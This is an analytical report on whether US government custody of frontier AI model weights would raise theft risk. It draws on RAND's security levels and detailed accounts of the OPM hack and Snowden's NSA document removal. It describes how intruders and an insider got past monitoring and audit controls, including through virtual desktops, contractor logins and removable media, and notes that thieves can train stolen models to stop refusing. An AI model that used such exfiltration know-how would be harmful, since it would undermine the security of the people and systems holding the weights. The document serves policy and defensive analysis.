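# US government security breaches as evidence on whether the government could keep AI model weights safe

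## Model weights, government custody and the question the breaches bear on

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. Anyone with the file that stores them and suitable chips can run the model with all its capabilities. The companies that make the most capable ("frontier") models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, mostly keep the weights private and let customers use the models over the internet.

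A government might want the file too. It might want a model that no company can switch off, or it might think that a file this dangerous belongs with people who guard military secrets. The second reason assumes that the government would guard the file well, and the United States has a public record of security breaches. Since 2013 it has lost a huge collection of documents to a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), its electronic spying service; the personnel records of millions of federal workers; hacking tools belonging to the NSA and to the Central Intelligence Agency; and classified papers that appeared on the chat service Discord. The question is whether this record implies that theft would become more or less likely if the US government took a copy of a frontier model's weights, or took the weights over, than if a well-defended developer kept them.

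### What a thief gets

Training an AI model costs far more than running it. RAND (2024), a policy research organisation whose team interviewed 32 experts about weight theft, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. Those models are old now, but the gap remains. A thief with the weights skips the data, the research and the months of computing, and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the architecture, which is the layout of the network that the weights fit into. The architecture is far less information than the weights, so an engineer can memorise it, and an attacker may be able to infer it from the weights.

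A copy of the weights file performs exactly as the original does. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner finds nothing missing. To detect the theft, somebody has to notice the copying while it happens or recognise the model later in someone else's hands. Frontier models ran to terabytes in 2024, and RAND expected them to grow. Their size makes a copy a little easier to spot on its way out than a document would be, but a terabyte still takes only a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit connection and fits on a pocket-sized drive.

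Sella Nevo, who directs the RAND centre behind the study, described the consequences of stolen weights in a podcast interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024). Developers can monitor what customers ask their models to do, but they can't monitor a thief who runs a stolen copy. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

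Once a model's weights are stolen, the developer cannot alter or revoke the thief's copy, and every further copy works as well as the first. By contrast, a company can cancel a leaked password, and a software maker can repair the flaw that a stolen hacking tool relies on. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The models came from Meta, in 2023, and the French company Mistral, in early 2024.

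Nevo said that whether the harm from a stolen model fades as better models come out depends on the concern. In a race between countries, a stolen model loses value over time, though it might still give the thief years of advantage. "Years" looks too long for 2026. IAPS's *After Mythos*, a set of policy proposals, puts China's AI ecosystem seven to eight months behind the American frontier, so a Chinese thief might gain a lead closer to that. For misuse, Nevo saw little comfort in newer models, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer has moved on to a stronger one.

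### Three ways to hold the weights

Government custody means that a government body, or a contractor acting for it, holds a usable copy of the weights on systems it controls. Officials who test a model over a connection to the developer's servers do not have custody, because the weights stay on those servers.

With an added copy, the developer sends the weights to the government and keeps its own. RAND calls a setting where a separate organisation runs the model itself "on-premises deployment", and lists it among those in which weights need protection. It also counts extra, less secure copies among its 38 routes to theft, and warns that a weak copy elsewhere can defeat otherwise comprehensive defences. In one of its examples, a thief took a laptop on which an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs had records on 17.5 million veterans and serving troops.

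President Trump's June 2026 directive on AI in national security favours giving the government its own copies of model weights but stops short of ordering it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable or degrade an AI system on which the armed forces depend, or materially modify it without approval. A contract might achieve this, but a copy on the government's own computers would do so more reliably. The directive also orders a plan for high-security computing sites, and exchanges for sharing models across enclaves (separately protected parts of government networks). If the shared models include frontier weights, one added copy could become several. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What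 Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the national security agencies run on AI infrastructure they do not own, which gives them a motive to hold their own copies.

In a transfer, the government's copy replaces the developer's. The closest proposal in recent debate is nationalisation, which Ackerman (2026) demanded in October in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. He argued that so dangerous a technology should not stay with "oligarchs", a concern about power more than theft. Adam Thierer took the opposite side in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A transfer would leave a single holder to defend only if the company also found and destroyed its backups and the partly trained versions saved during training, which RAND names as copies that people forget they have.

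The developer can also keep the weights while the government helps with or supervises their security. Trump's memorandum also provides for this, giving agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies. These might include shared threat intelligence, joint exercises in attacking the companies' systems, help with vetting staff and better protection for data centres. IAPS wants the NSA to extend its existing industry partnerships to the developers and data centres that house frontier weights. IFP, a policy institute, wants the NSA and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to teach AI companies their techniques for auditing code. Companies could decline this help, but Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat the labs' security as a national security responsibility and stop leaving it to them as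 a business decision.

Whether a president could lawfully compel a developer to hand over weights is a separate question from whether they would be safe afterwards.

### RAND's five security levels

Comparing a government's defences with a company's requires a common scale. RAND built one that defines each level by the kind of attacker a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it requires |
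| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who spray attacks at everyone | Basic access controls and logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort | Weights on servers only, never on local devices; logs of all sensitive interactions |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists, insiders | Central storage; software that lets staff use weights but resists copying; two independent layers of defence |
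| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers, of a kind they can run over 100 times a year | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states, a handful in all | A completely isolated network; protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented material; eight layers |

An insider steals or leaks by using access that came with a job. RAND leaves insiders out of the threats that SL2 addresses, but calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. So a government network or a company that does everything in the first two rows well may still have no real protection against theft or leaks by its own staff.

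A hardened developer is an AI company that has built defences against skilled criminals, insiders and at least some state attackers, which means it meets all of SL3 and part of SL4. The term is a standard of comparison, and how close actual companies come to it must be judged from their own security records.

The table makes the top of the scale look more settled than it is. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3's measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could do much to hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. This is a reason to involve the government, but it could help with defences without holding the weights. SL5 also borrows the government's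 own standard for its most closely held secrets, which is a little awkward because some of the breaches happened under that standard.

### How the government guards a secret

In the American system, a person first needs a clearance, which the government grants after a background investigation and which covers material up to a given grade (Confidential, Secret or Top Secret). Under the need-to-know rule, the person's job must also require the particular secret. The most sensitive material is kept in compartments, which are separately controlled sets of secrets that only named people may see. Compartmented intelligence is labelled Sensitive Compartmented Information, the "SCI" in "TS/SCI". Agencies keep classified files on isolated networks with no ordinary connection to the internet, so an attacker usually needs a person or a device on the inside. RAND nonetheless lists digital access to such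 networks as one route to theft.

Need-to-know rules and compartments both limit how many people have access, and a calculation by Nevo shows why this matters for weights. If 50 employees can each read the full file, and the head of the company is 98% sure that each one won't leak it, the chance that none of them does is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 0.36, assuming they act independently. The chance of at least one leak is then nearly two-thirds. The 98% is an illustrative figure, not a measurement, and the result depends heavily on it. At 99.9%, the same 50 people give a risk of about 5%. In either case, each extra person who can copy the file adds risk, with or without a clearance.

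RAND's experts also disagreed about this. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless at most a few dozen people have authorised access, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND eases the dispute with the copy-resistant software in the SL3 row, which lets people work with a model without being able to copy its weights. A clearance system on its own has no equivalent, because it controls who may read a secret, but those people can often copy what they read.

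### Why the question is live in 2026

This year the White House has taken a large part in deciding who gets frontier models. In April Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had breakthrough hacking abilities. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets developers volunteer to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get them, and to work with officials to choose those partners. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced them out of public use. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) gives a critical account of these events and adds that OpenAI then limited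 the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. The White House calls participation voluntary, but Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) relays CNBC reporting that by July the administration was dictating which companies could have Anthropic's and OpenAI's new models.

The government could control who uses a model without having custody of it. The June order provides for "access", which could mean a login or a file, and does not mention weights. The detailed framework might settle which is meant. The administration finalised it in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers. Even without weights, the government would hold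 information worth stealing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned in July that federal systems holding possibly sensitive model details in one place could become a target.

### What to ask of each breach

Calls for better protection often reach for the armed forces as the model. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025), for instance, wanted "military-grade safeguards" that could withstand determined states. The breaches are a test of how such safeguards perform in the hands of the people who invented them. It is an imperfect test, since secrets that stayed secret make no news, and many successful thefts make none either: national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Nobody can work out a rate of theft from five famous failures. They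 can show which routes worked, and the same questions apply to each:

- What did the thief take, and which agency or contractor was holding it?
- Who was the thief, and by what route did the material get out?
- How much of it was there?
- How long did the loss go unnoticed, and who noticed it?
- Would the same route reach model weights?

Discovering a theft in time matters more for weights than for most secrets, because once a copy is gone, there is nothing to cancel or repair. If an agency first learned of a theft from a newspaper story or a post by the thief, its own monitoring had failed while the theft could still have been stopped. The quantity of data taken bears directly on the last question, because a terabyte of weights cannot be photographed or carried out folded in a pocket, as a document can. A systems administrator with a portable drive and permission to read the whole server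 might be able to take it.

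## The theft of personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) is the US government's human resources agency. In 2014 it also ran the background investigations for most agencies' security clearances and kept the results, which could include an applicant's drug use, debts and psychiatric treatment. In 2014 and 2015 hackers copied background files on 21.5 million people, the personnel records of 4.2 million current and former federal employees, and the fingerprints of 5.6 million people. Most observers believe the hackers were working with the Chinese government.

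The fullest public account is the House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), which the Republican majority's staff wrote after a year-long investigation. The committee's Democrats declined to support it, but the two sides disagree mainly about who was to blame and much less about what happened.

### One intruder watched, another missed

Malware that investigators found in 2015 shows that attackers had been inside OPM's network since at least July 2012. OPM learned of an intruder on 20 March 2014 from US-CERT, the Department of Homeland Security's emergency team for computer attacks, which passed on a third party's report that data was leaving the network. OPM's own monitoring had not alerted it. According to Krebs on Security (2016), OPM and US-CERT then watched the intruder for some weeks to gather counterintelligence.

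While the government watched during those weeks, the intruder copied documents about the systems that held the background investigations, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016). A witness who had worked on the response told the committee that the documents would show an attacker how the systems fitted together, and might contain account names and machine addresses.

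On 7 May a second hacker logged in using the OPM credentials of an employee of KeyPoint Government Solutions, a company that carried out background checks for OPM. The hacker installed malware and a back door (a hidden way into a network that bypasses the normal login), and OPM noticed none of this.

OPM saw the first intruder install keystroke-recording software on the workstations of several database administrators. Administrators' passwords give access to far more than an ordinary employee's, and the intruder was getting close to the background files. CBS News quoted Jeff Wagner, OPM's director of IT security operations, as saying that the danger now was letting the intruder stay too long. On 27 May OPM removed the first intruder in a clean-up it called the "Big Bang". The second intruder kept the access it had gained on 7 May and used it in June to reach servers that supported the background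 investigations, and the thefts followed over the next nine months.

| What the hackers took | When | People affected | Time until OPM noticed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Background investigation files | July to August 2014 | 21.5 million | At least seven months |
| Personnel records | December 2014 | 4.2 million | About four months |
| Fingerprints | Around 26 March 2015 | 5.6 million | About three weeks |

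In July 2014, OPM told the press that hackers had taken some material that year but no personal information. The theft of the background files may have begun that same month.

OPM kept the personnel records in a data centre belonging to the Interior Department, and the hacker reached it through OPM's own network. Interior's chief information officer testified that the hacker had access to the centre's wider environment, although investigators had found no sign that anyone else's data had been stolen. The safety of model weights kept at a shared government site would likewise depend partly on how well the other tenants secured their connections to it.

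On 15 April 2015, 343 days after the second hacker entered OPM's network, a contractor in the agency's security operations group reported suspicious traffic to opmsecurity.org. The address looked official, but somebody had registered it a year earlier under the name Steve Rogers, the alter ego of the comic-book hero Captain America.

### What OPM lacked

Two-factor authentication requires something besides a password, such as a smart card, so a stolen password is not enough to log in. Federal agencies had long been required to use it, but OPM did not introduce it for remote logins until early 2015. The majority's staff concluded that doing so sooner would have cut off the intruder's continued access. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies, draws the same lesson in its *Cyber Aware Case Study*. This seems right for the login of 7 May,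 which relied on a contractor's credentials. It is less certain for what came later, because a hacker with a back door does not need to log in. The intruder took the fingerprint data in late March 2015, when the new requirement may already have been in force.

Congress had the agency's other weaknesses in writing before the discovery. In testimony printed in the House Oversight Committee's *OPM* (2016), Michael Esser, from the office of OPM's inspector general (its independent internal auditor), said that every annual security audit from 2007 to 2013 had raised serious concerns about how OPM managed security. Staff with no technical background often managed a system's security in addition to their full-time jobs. By the end of 2014, 11 major systems were running without a valid security authorisation. OPM had no accurate list of its servers and databases, and its scans for software flaws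 missed some servers.

In November 2014 the inspector general recommended that OPM's director, Katherine Archuleta, consider shutting down the unauthorised systems. Archuleta declined. She told the committee that she had to consider all the work that depended on them, and that the hackers were already inside when the recommendation arrived. The hackers were inside by then, but they had not yet taken the personnel records or the fingerprints. A shutdown might have protected either, depending on which systems it covered. It would certainly have disrupted OPM's work, since by the committee chairman's account about 65% of everything OPM operated sat on two of the unauthorised systems. An agency whose daily work ran on a frontier model would have the same reason to keep a server running despite doubts about its security.

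OPM also logged so little of its network activity that the country would never know with complete certainty which documents the hackers took, according to the majority's staff, quoted in Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016). RAND asks for basic logs at SL1, the level meant to stop amateurs, so OPM's defences might not have met even that level when a foreign state's hackers attacked.

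The chairman, Jason Chaffetz, pressed Archuleta on why the files were not encrypted. She replied that some of OPM's networks were too old, and that an intruder with proper credentials can often decrypt the data anyway. The old networks were OPM's own failing, but the second problem also applies to model weights. A computer normally has to decrypt a model to run it, so encrypting the stored file does little against a thief logged in as someone authorized to run or administer the model. Special hardware can keep the decrypted copy out of reach, but an agency has to buy it and set it up properly.

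Much of the data the hackers took did not need to be on OPM's network. At a second hearing, the House Oversight Committee (2015) heard the complaint that the agency had not removed the background files of people it was no longer investigating. The equivalent for model weights would be the forgotten copies that RAND warns about.

OPM spent about $7 million a year on cybersecurity from 2013 to 2015, or roughly 33 cents a year for each person whose background file was stolen. The Department of Agriculture spent $83 million on cybersecurity in 2015.

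### The replies, and the contractors

Elijah Cummings, the committee's senior Democrat, responded with his own memo. *Cummings Releases Staff Memo on Cyber Attacks Against OPM* (House Oversight Democrats, 2016) summarises it. He objected that the Republicans had neglected the role of contractors. He said a sophisticated adversary had run one planned campaign against OPM and the companies working for it, and that the government's security requirements for those companies were inadequate. He also defended OPM's chief information officer, Donna Seymour, whose resignation Chaffetz had demanded at least five times. He said tools she had deployed caught the hackers after everyone else, including the intelligence agencies, had missed them.

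A competing account credited the discovery to CyTech, a company that had demonstrated its software at OPM. The House Oversight Democrats' *Evidence Obtained By Committee Debunks Claim That CyTech Was First to Discover* (2016) puts OPM's discovery five or six days before the demonstration, and the committee majority's timeline also has OPM reporting the suspicious traffic first. According to Federal News Network, Beth Cobert, by then OPM's acting director, wrote on her blog that the majority's account did not fully reflect where the agency stood in 2016, but she did not contest the history.

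The majority's finding that the breach was preventable is therefore a judgement by one party's staff, though the lack of two-factor authentication gives it a good deal of support. Cummings's point about contractors matters at least as much for the security of model weights. According to The Intercept (2015), OPM officials said that the hackers had stolen the login from KeyPoint. The Associated Press (2015) reported two hacks of KeyPoint, one affecting up to 390,000 people connected with Homeland Security and another affecting 48,000. USIS, another company that did background checks for OPM, was also hacked in 2014.

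A government body that held weights would probably give logins to contractors too, including those who maintained its servers and perhaps the developer's own engineers. If one of those logins gave access to the weights, the agency's security would be only as good as the contractor's. AI developers face the same risk from their own suppliers, but a government copy of the weights would add a second set of contractors.

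A model's size would not have protected it either. If each background file took up 100 kilobytes, which is a guess, the whole collection would come to about two terabytes, comparable to the weights of a frontier model in 2024. The hackers had two months to move the data, and OPM did not detect any of it leaving.

### Intelligence secrets on an ordinary network

OPM's files were valuable to spies, but they were stored on the systems of a civilian agency with a small security budget. Joel Brenner, a former senior counsel at the NSA, called them "crown jewel material". The files could help spies identify CIA officers. The CIA investigated its own recruits, so an employee listed at a US embassy but missing from OPM's files might well be a CIA officer. Krebs on Security, citing the *Washington Post*, wrote that the CIA withdrew a number of officers from Beijing as a result.

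Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, said there was no fixing the loss, because the information stays useful until the people it describes grow old. The files describe the debts and private troubles of people with clearances, so a foreign service that wanted to steal model weights could use them to start looking for an insider at a government computing site.

The OPM breach shows that a secret gets the protection of the network it is stored on, however valuable the secret is. We can learn little from the breach about how the NSA would guard a file in a classified compartment, but much more about what could happen if officials treated model weights as ordinary software and put them on an unclassified civilian server.

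### Which civilian agencies might receive weights

The Department of Energy is the strongest candidate to hold model weights. Its national laboratories have supercomputers, and one of them, Los Alamos, already holds frontier weights. The department also includes the National Nuclear Security Administration, which hackers breached in 2025. The Department of Commerce houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models, although it can run many tests without holding the weights. The Department of Homeland Security is a more speculative candidate. Its cybersecurity agency, CISA, might want its own model to look for flaws in government networks without sending the details to a company.

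In June 2026, KPMG auditors found eight areas for improvement in the Department of Energy's cybersecurity and IT management, according to *Audit Identifies 8 Improvement Areas in DOE Cybersecurity & IT Governance Program* (Edwards, 2026). Hackers got into a Department of Homeland Security information network this summer, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, will examine the breach. A person familiar with the review told DiMolfetta (2026), in *Watchdog to examine summertime hack of DHS information network, other incidents*, that the GAO would probably fault the department for notifying Congress late.

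### Civilian security since 2015

OPM improved its security. By June 2016 it reported having two-factor authentication for all users and software to stop sensitive data such as social security numbers from leaving the network. The government also set up a new bureau for background investigations and had the Defense Department run the bureau's systems. But GAO's *Information Security* (2017) found that OPM had completed only 11 of the 19 improvements that US-CERT recommended after the breaches.

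Some of the same gaps remain across the civilian government. In December 2024 CISA ordered agencies to adopt a set of secure settings for their cloud services by June 2025. Starks (2026), in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*, reports that Homeland Security's inspector general found 88 of 102 agencies had not adopted all the settings, and 78 still had not by February 2026. These counts include agencies that missed only one mandatory setting, so they may make the average agency look worse than it is. But some agencies had not adopted the setting that enforces multifactor authentication, the control OPM lacked. The inspector general also concluded that CISA has no power to make agencies comply.

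The House Oversight Committee's first recommendation in 2016 was to move federal security towards "zero trust", in which a network checks every user and device on every request, including requests from inside the network. If OPM had worked that way, attackers with one contractor's login should not have been able to move so easily to the background files and then to Interior's data centre. In November 2026, GAO's *Cybersecurity* found that only 5 of 22 civilian agencies had zero trust plans that addressed all the federal guidance GAO checked. Agencies cited shortages of staff and money, among other reasons. GAO assessed the agencies' plans, and an agency with an incomplete plan may still have decent defences.

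FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says* (2026) reported that none of 24 agencies had fully addressed the practices GAO selected for encryption that can withstand quantum computers. This finding matters less for weights, because a spy who copies encrypted weights today may have to wait years to decrypt them, and the model will be old by then.

A later intrusion at the Treasury shows that the problem extends beyond audit scores. On 8 December 2024 BeyondTrust, a software company, told the Treasury that a hacker had obtained a key protecting its remote support service. The hacker used the key to get into Treasury employees' workstations and read unclassified documents. In a letter to the Senate Banking Committee on 30 December, the Treasury attributed the intrusion to a hacking group backed by the Chinese state. As at OPM, the hacker got in through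 a supplier, and the first warning came from outside. At the Internal Revenue Service, the Treasury's tax-collecting arm, auditors sampled seven systems this year and found that six had critical flaws still unfixed after the 30 days allowed, according to *IRS Cybersecurity Program Was Not Effective for Fiscal Year 2026, Says Report* (O'Bannon, 2026).

In August 2025 the federal judiciary announced that it was strengthening the protection of sensitive case documents after "escalated cyberattacks" on its electronic filing system. Most filings are public, but the system also holds sealed ones, and the courts responded by restricting access to the sensitive documents. Like OPM's network, the filing system was large and built for routine business but also held a smaller store of secrets.

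Oversight may be weakening too. An inspector general documented OPM's failings, and the average inspector general's office in a Cabinet department has shrunk by 19% since the end of 2024, according to a Partnership for Public Service study described in Newhouse (2026), *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval*.

The government can also put data on civilian systems at risk by giving more people access to it. In January 2025 President Trump set up the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) and told agency heads to give its central staff full and prompt access to all unclassified records and computer systems. GAO's *DOGE* (2026) concluded in September that Congress and the public lack assurance that several agencies protected their data. This is not a finding of theft, and GAO had trouble finding out more. FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall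 GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026) named four agencies that gave the auditors incomplete information and two others that did not engage at all. One of the four was the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which is part of Commerce. On its face, an order with this wording would have covered a weights file on an unclassified server at Commerce, and more people could then have copied the file without breaking in.

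## Edward Snowden's removal of documents from the NSA

Unlike OPM, which had kept intelligence secrets on an ordinary office network, the NSA kept its secrets on isolated classified networks open only to people with clearances. Edward Snowden, a contractor working as a systems administrator at the agency's site in Hawaii, still took a huge collection of them. He gave journalists documents about American surveillance, which they began publishing in June 2013. By then he was in Hong Kong, and later that month he flew to Moscow. Russia granted him asylum. Many people think the disclosures served the public, but the same method would have worked just as well for someone who wanted to sell the documents.

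The most detailed official account is the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), which the government has declassified with many redactions. Unlike the OPM investigation, the review began with the agreement of the committee's leaders from both parties. The committee was hostile to Snowden, whom it called a "serial exaggerator and fabricator", and its staff never spoke to him. To avoid interfering with a future trial, they did not interview his colleagues either, and relied on officials who had read reports of interviews with them. The review's account of how he copied the files is more reliable because it draws on the NSA's forensic reconstruction.

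### How an administrator collected the files

In 2012 Snowden was working as a systems administrator for Dell, which supplied technical staff to the NSA. Systems administrators install updates, move files and repair faults, so they need accounts with far-reaching access. Security staff call people with such accounts privileged users. Part of Snowden's job was to move large numbers of files between internal servers.

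On 12 July 2012 Snowden started downloading in bulk. He used ordinary tools that the NSA kept on its classified networks for administrators, along with simple scripts to work through long lists of pages. None of this took advanced computer skills, according to the committee. The tools copied everything they reached, regardless of subject, on the NSA's internal network and on other intelligence agencies' classified pages.

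He then used his administrator's rights to search other employees' personal network drives. An administrator who can maintain a drive can usually read it too, so no technical control enforced the need-to-know rule against him.

Even Snowden's account could not reach some material. The committee wrote that he asked several colleagues for their credentials and got them by misleading people, and that one of those colleagues later lost a clearance and resigned. In a public question-and-answer session in January 2014, Snowden had said that he never stole passwords or tricked his co-workers. If the committee is right, the colleagues broke a basic security rule by sharing their credentials with someone they had good reason to regard as technical support.

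The files he copied included the questions and answers for an entrance test to the NSA's hacking unit, where he had applied for a job. He took the test in September 2012, passed, and turned down the offer because he thought the salary was too low.

Snowden still had to get the files out of the building, and he knew that the NSA logged what people did on standard desktop computers connected to its network. In late August 2012 he asked for a desktop computer that only displayed a virtual desktop running on a server. NSA Hawaii was halfway through a move to virtual desktops and was using up the many ordinary computers it had recently bought by running them this way. The set-up was common there and needed no special approval. It also left a gap in the auditing that Snowden used to move files onto removable media. The committee found no evidence that the NSA had known about the gap.

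In late March 2013 Snowden moved to another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, as an analyst, where he could reach more documents. His new desk did not have the same kind of computer as his old one, so he drove 20 minutes to his old building after hours and used his old desk, although his new job did not require him to go there. Closing his access to the old workstation when he changed jobs would have cut off this route.

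### Why no alert fired

The NSA had alerts for abnormal network traffic, but none went off while Snowden gathered the files, because his job was to transfer large amounts of data.

In 2012, one of Snowden's fellow administrators did notice that his personal network drive held far more data than most employees' and asked him what he was doing. Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his job, and the matter seems to have ended there.

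Monitoring model weights would run into the same difficulty. Administrators have to copy the weights onto new machines and into backups, so an alarm set to go off at a terabyte would go off during ordinary work. The hardware limits on outgoing data that RAND calls for at SL4 don't require anyone to guess an administrator's intentions. But they apply to the network connection, so they wouldn't stop someone from copying the weights onto a drive plugged into a server inside the network.

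The committee thought some fairly simple changes would have stopped Snowden or greatly reduced what he took. The NSA could have automatically detected misuse of the download tools. It could also have disabled the USB ports and disc drives of people who didn't need them for work, and required two people for any transfer to removable media. The two-person rule looks the strongest of these, since Snowden would have had to deceive someone every time he filled a drive. He might sometimes have managed it, given how easily he explained away the unusual amount of data on his network drive.

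In May 2013 Snowden told his supervisor that he needed two weeks' unpaid leave for medical treatment, and flew to Hong Kong. Booz Allen started looking for him on 3 June, when he did not return, and reported him to the NSA's security office on 5 June. The *Guardian* published the first of the documents the same day, 328 days after the bulk downloading began. Nothing in the unredacted parts of the committee's account suggests that the NSA's monitoring had raised any alarm before then.

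### What the figure of 1.5 million counts

The committee wrote that Snowden removed 1.5 million classified documents. This is the intelligence agencies' estimate of what he took from two classified networks, the NSA's own and one that all the intelligence agencies share. It excludes 374,000 blank documents that he downloaded from an Army message system. Someone choosing documents one at a time would not collect that many blank ones, so he probably gathered much of the collection indiscriminately. The committee thought he was unlikely to know everything in it.

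Counting a document as removed therefore does not mean that anyone read it, passed it on or published it. By August 2016 the press had published or referred to fewer than 1,500 documents, or less than 0.1 per cent of the total. Officials believed that Snowden had picked up other documents while collecting the published ones. Because they could not establish who held which documents, the Defense Department reviewed all 1.5 million as a precaution. The intelligence agencies assessed the damage from only a small part of them.

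Snowden disputes the count. In 2014 he told *Vanity Fair* that officials knew he did not have 1.7 million files, a figure then in circulation, and suggested that they would not admit how poor the NSA's auditing was. The committee noted that he insisted he had not shared the full collection with anyone, but it also cited a Russian parliamentarian who had said that Snowden "did share intelligence" with Moscow. The parliamentarian's statement is weak evidence, and the government has redacted most of the committee's other evidence on this point.

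Barton Gellman, a journalist to whom Snowden had given documents, called the committee's published summary dishonest. Among other things, he disputed its statement that Snowden had never earned a high school equivalency certificate. The committee acknowledged in a footnote to the full review that an associate of Snowden's claimed to have seen official records of one from June 2004. This is a reason to be careful with what the committee wrote about Snowden's character and motives, though it has no bearing on how the files got out.

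The dispute over how many documents Snowden took would hardly matter for model weights, since a thief needs only one model. But three years after he left, the government still had only an estimate of what he had taken, and that kind of uncertainty would be a serious problem with weights. An agency that could not tell whether a departing administrator had copied a model would have to either assume it had been stolen or hope it had not.

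### What the vetting missed

Snowden held a Top Secret clearance and had worked for the CIA from 2006 to 2009, first as a trainee and then as a technician abroad. Over roughly seven months, his supervisor there recorded six counselling sessions about his behaviour. In 2008 he travelled home against orders, and his managers recommended that he not return to his post.

Little of this reached the NSA. On 31 March 2009, its security office checked the intelligence agencies' shared clearance database, found nothing against him, and soon approved him as a contractor. About three weeks after the check, an entry appeared in his record. The government has redacted its contents, but it was serious enough that in 2010 the CIA refused to let him work on CIA information again. The database did not alert the NSA to the change. The committee was unsure whether the NSA would have acted differently had it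 known.

Snowden's clearance came up for periodic review in the autumn of 2010. USIS, the background-check company that hackers later breached, carried out the reinvestigation for OPM and finished it in May 2011, reporting nothing derogatory. After the leak, the government's counterintelligence chief had the work checked and judged it incomplete. The investigators had not tried to verify Snowden's employment at the CIA or speak to his supervisors there. They had not independently checked his account of a past security violation, which he had reported himself. They had relied on only the two character references he listed, his mother and his girlfriend.

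The last check on Snowden was a counterintelligence polygraph in early 2012, before he moved to Hawaii. The first result was inconclusive, and he passed on a second attempt.

A better investigation would have shown that Snowden was a difficult employee with a poor record of following instructions, but it might not have shown that he would leak documents. The committee emphasized an email quarrel over a software update in June 2012, in which Snowden copied in a senior executive and received a sharp rebuke about three weeks before the downloads began. Snowden has said that his breaking point was the director of national intelligence's testimony to Congress in March 2013, eight months after the downloads began. The dates undermine his account, but such a quarrel is still a poor predictor of theft, since most people who have one never steal anything. In Nevo's calculation of the odds of a leak,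 vetting is an attempt to raise the 98% confidence in each employee. Technical controls determine how much one person can take when that confidence is misplaced.

### The Secure-the-Net reforms

The NSA responded in June 2013 with a campaign called Secure the Net, which grew to 40 measures for tightening control of its computers, data and staff. The agency's director wanted them all finished by June 2015, but that month the agency told Congress it had completed 34.

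Congress had the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General audit the NSA's security measures. The auditors picked seven measures dealing with privileged access, which they judged to carry the highest risk. In the first half of 2016 they visited the NSA's headquarters and sites in Texas, Utah and North Carolina. They issued their report in August 2016, the same month FBI agents found a large amount of classified material at the home of another NSA contractor, Harold Martin.

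| Measure | What the auditors found in 2016 |
| --- | --- |
| Design a new system of administration with tiers of access | Done |
| Work out how many systems administrators there were | Done, and some users lost rights they did not need |
| Require two people to enter data centres and machine rooms | Partly done; server racks left unlocked |
| Require administrators to prove their identity in two ways | Partly done; some high-risk users not covered |
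| Use technology to oversee what privileged users do | Not done effectively |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not done; the number rose |
| Reduce the number of people allowed to use removable media for data transfers | Not done; the number rose |

The auditors saw unlocked racks, the cabinets that hold servers, at the sites in Texas, Utah and North Carolina. Anyone who can open a rack can reach the machines directly. The NSA had no guidance on managing the keys, and the auditors also thought it monitored people too little once they were inside. Two-person entry gives less protection under those conditions, because one person can reach the servers when the other looks away. If one of those racks had held a model's weights, the last physical barrier around them would have been open.

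Before the campaign, the NSA also did not know how many privileged users it had. When the auditors asked for the original list of these users, officials said it had been a spreadsheet kept by hand, which they no longer had. The list of data transfer agents, the staff allowed to move data on removable media, had become corrupted in the months before the breach.

In January 2014 the NSA required everyone who wanted to be a data transfer agent to submit a new application. Fewer people applied than the agency's unsupported estimate of the earlier total, so it recorded a reduction and declared the measure complete. The number of approved agents then rose for the next year. The NSA also revoked some privileged users' rights and made them reapply, and the number of privileged users rose afterwards too. Nevo's calculation about 50 employees assumes that the number of employees is known, but the NSA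 had only an estimate of how many data transfer agents it started with.

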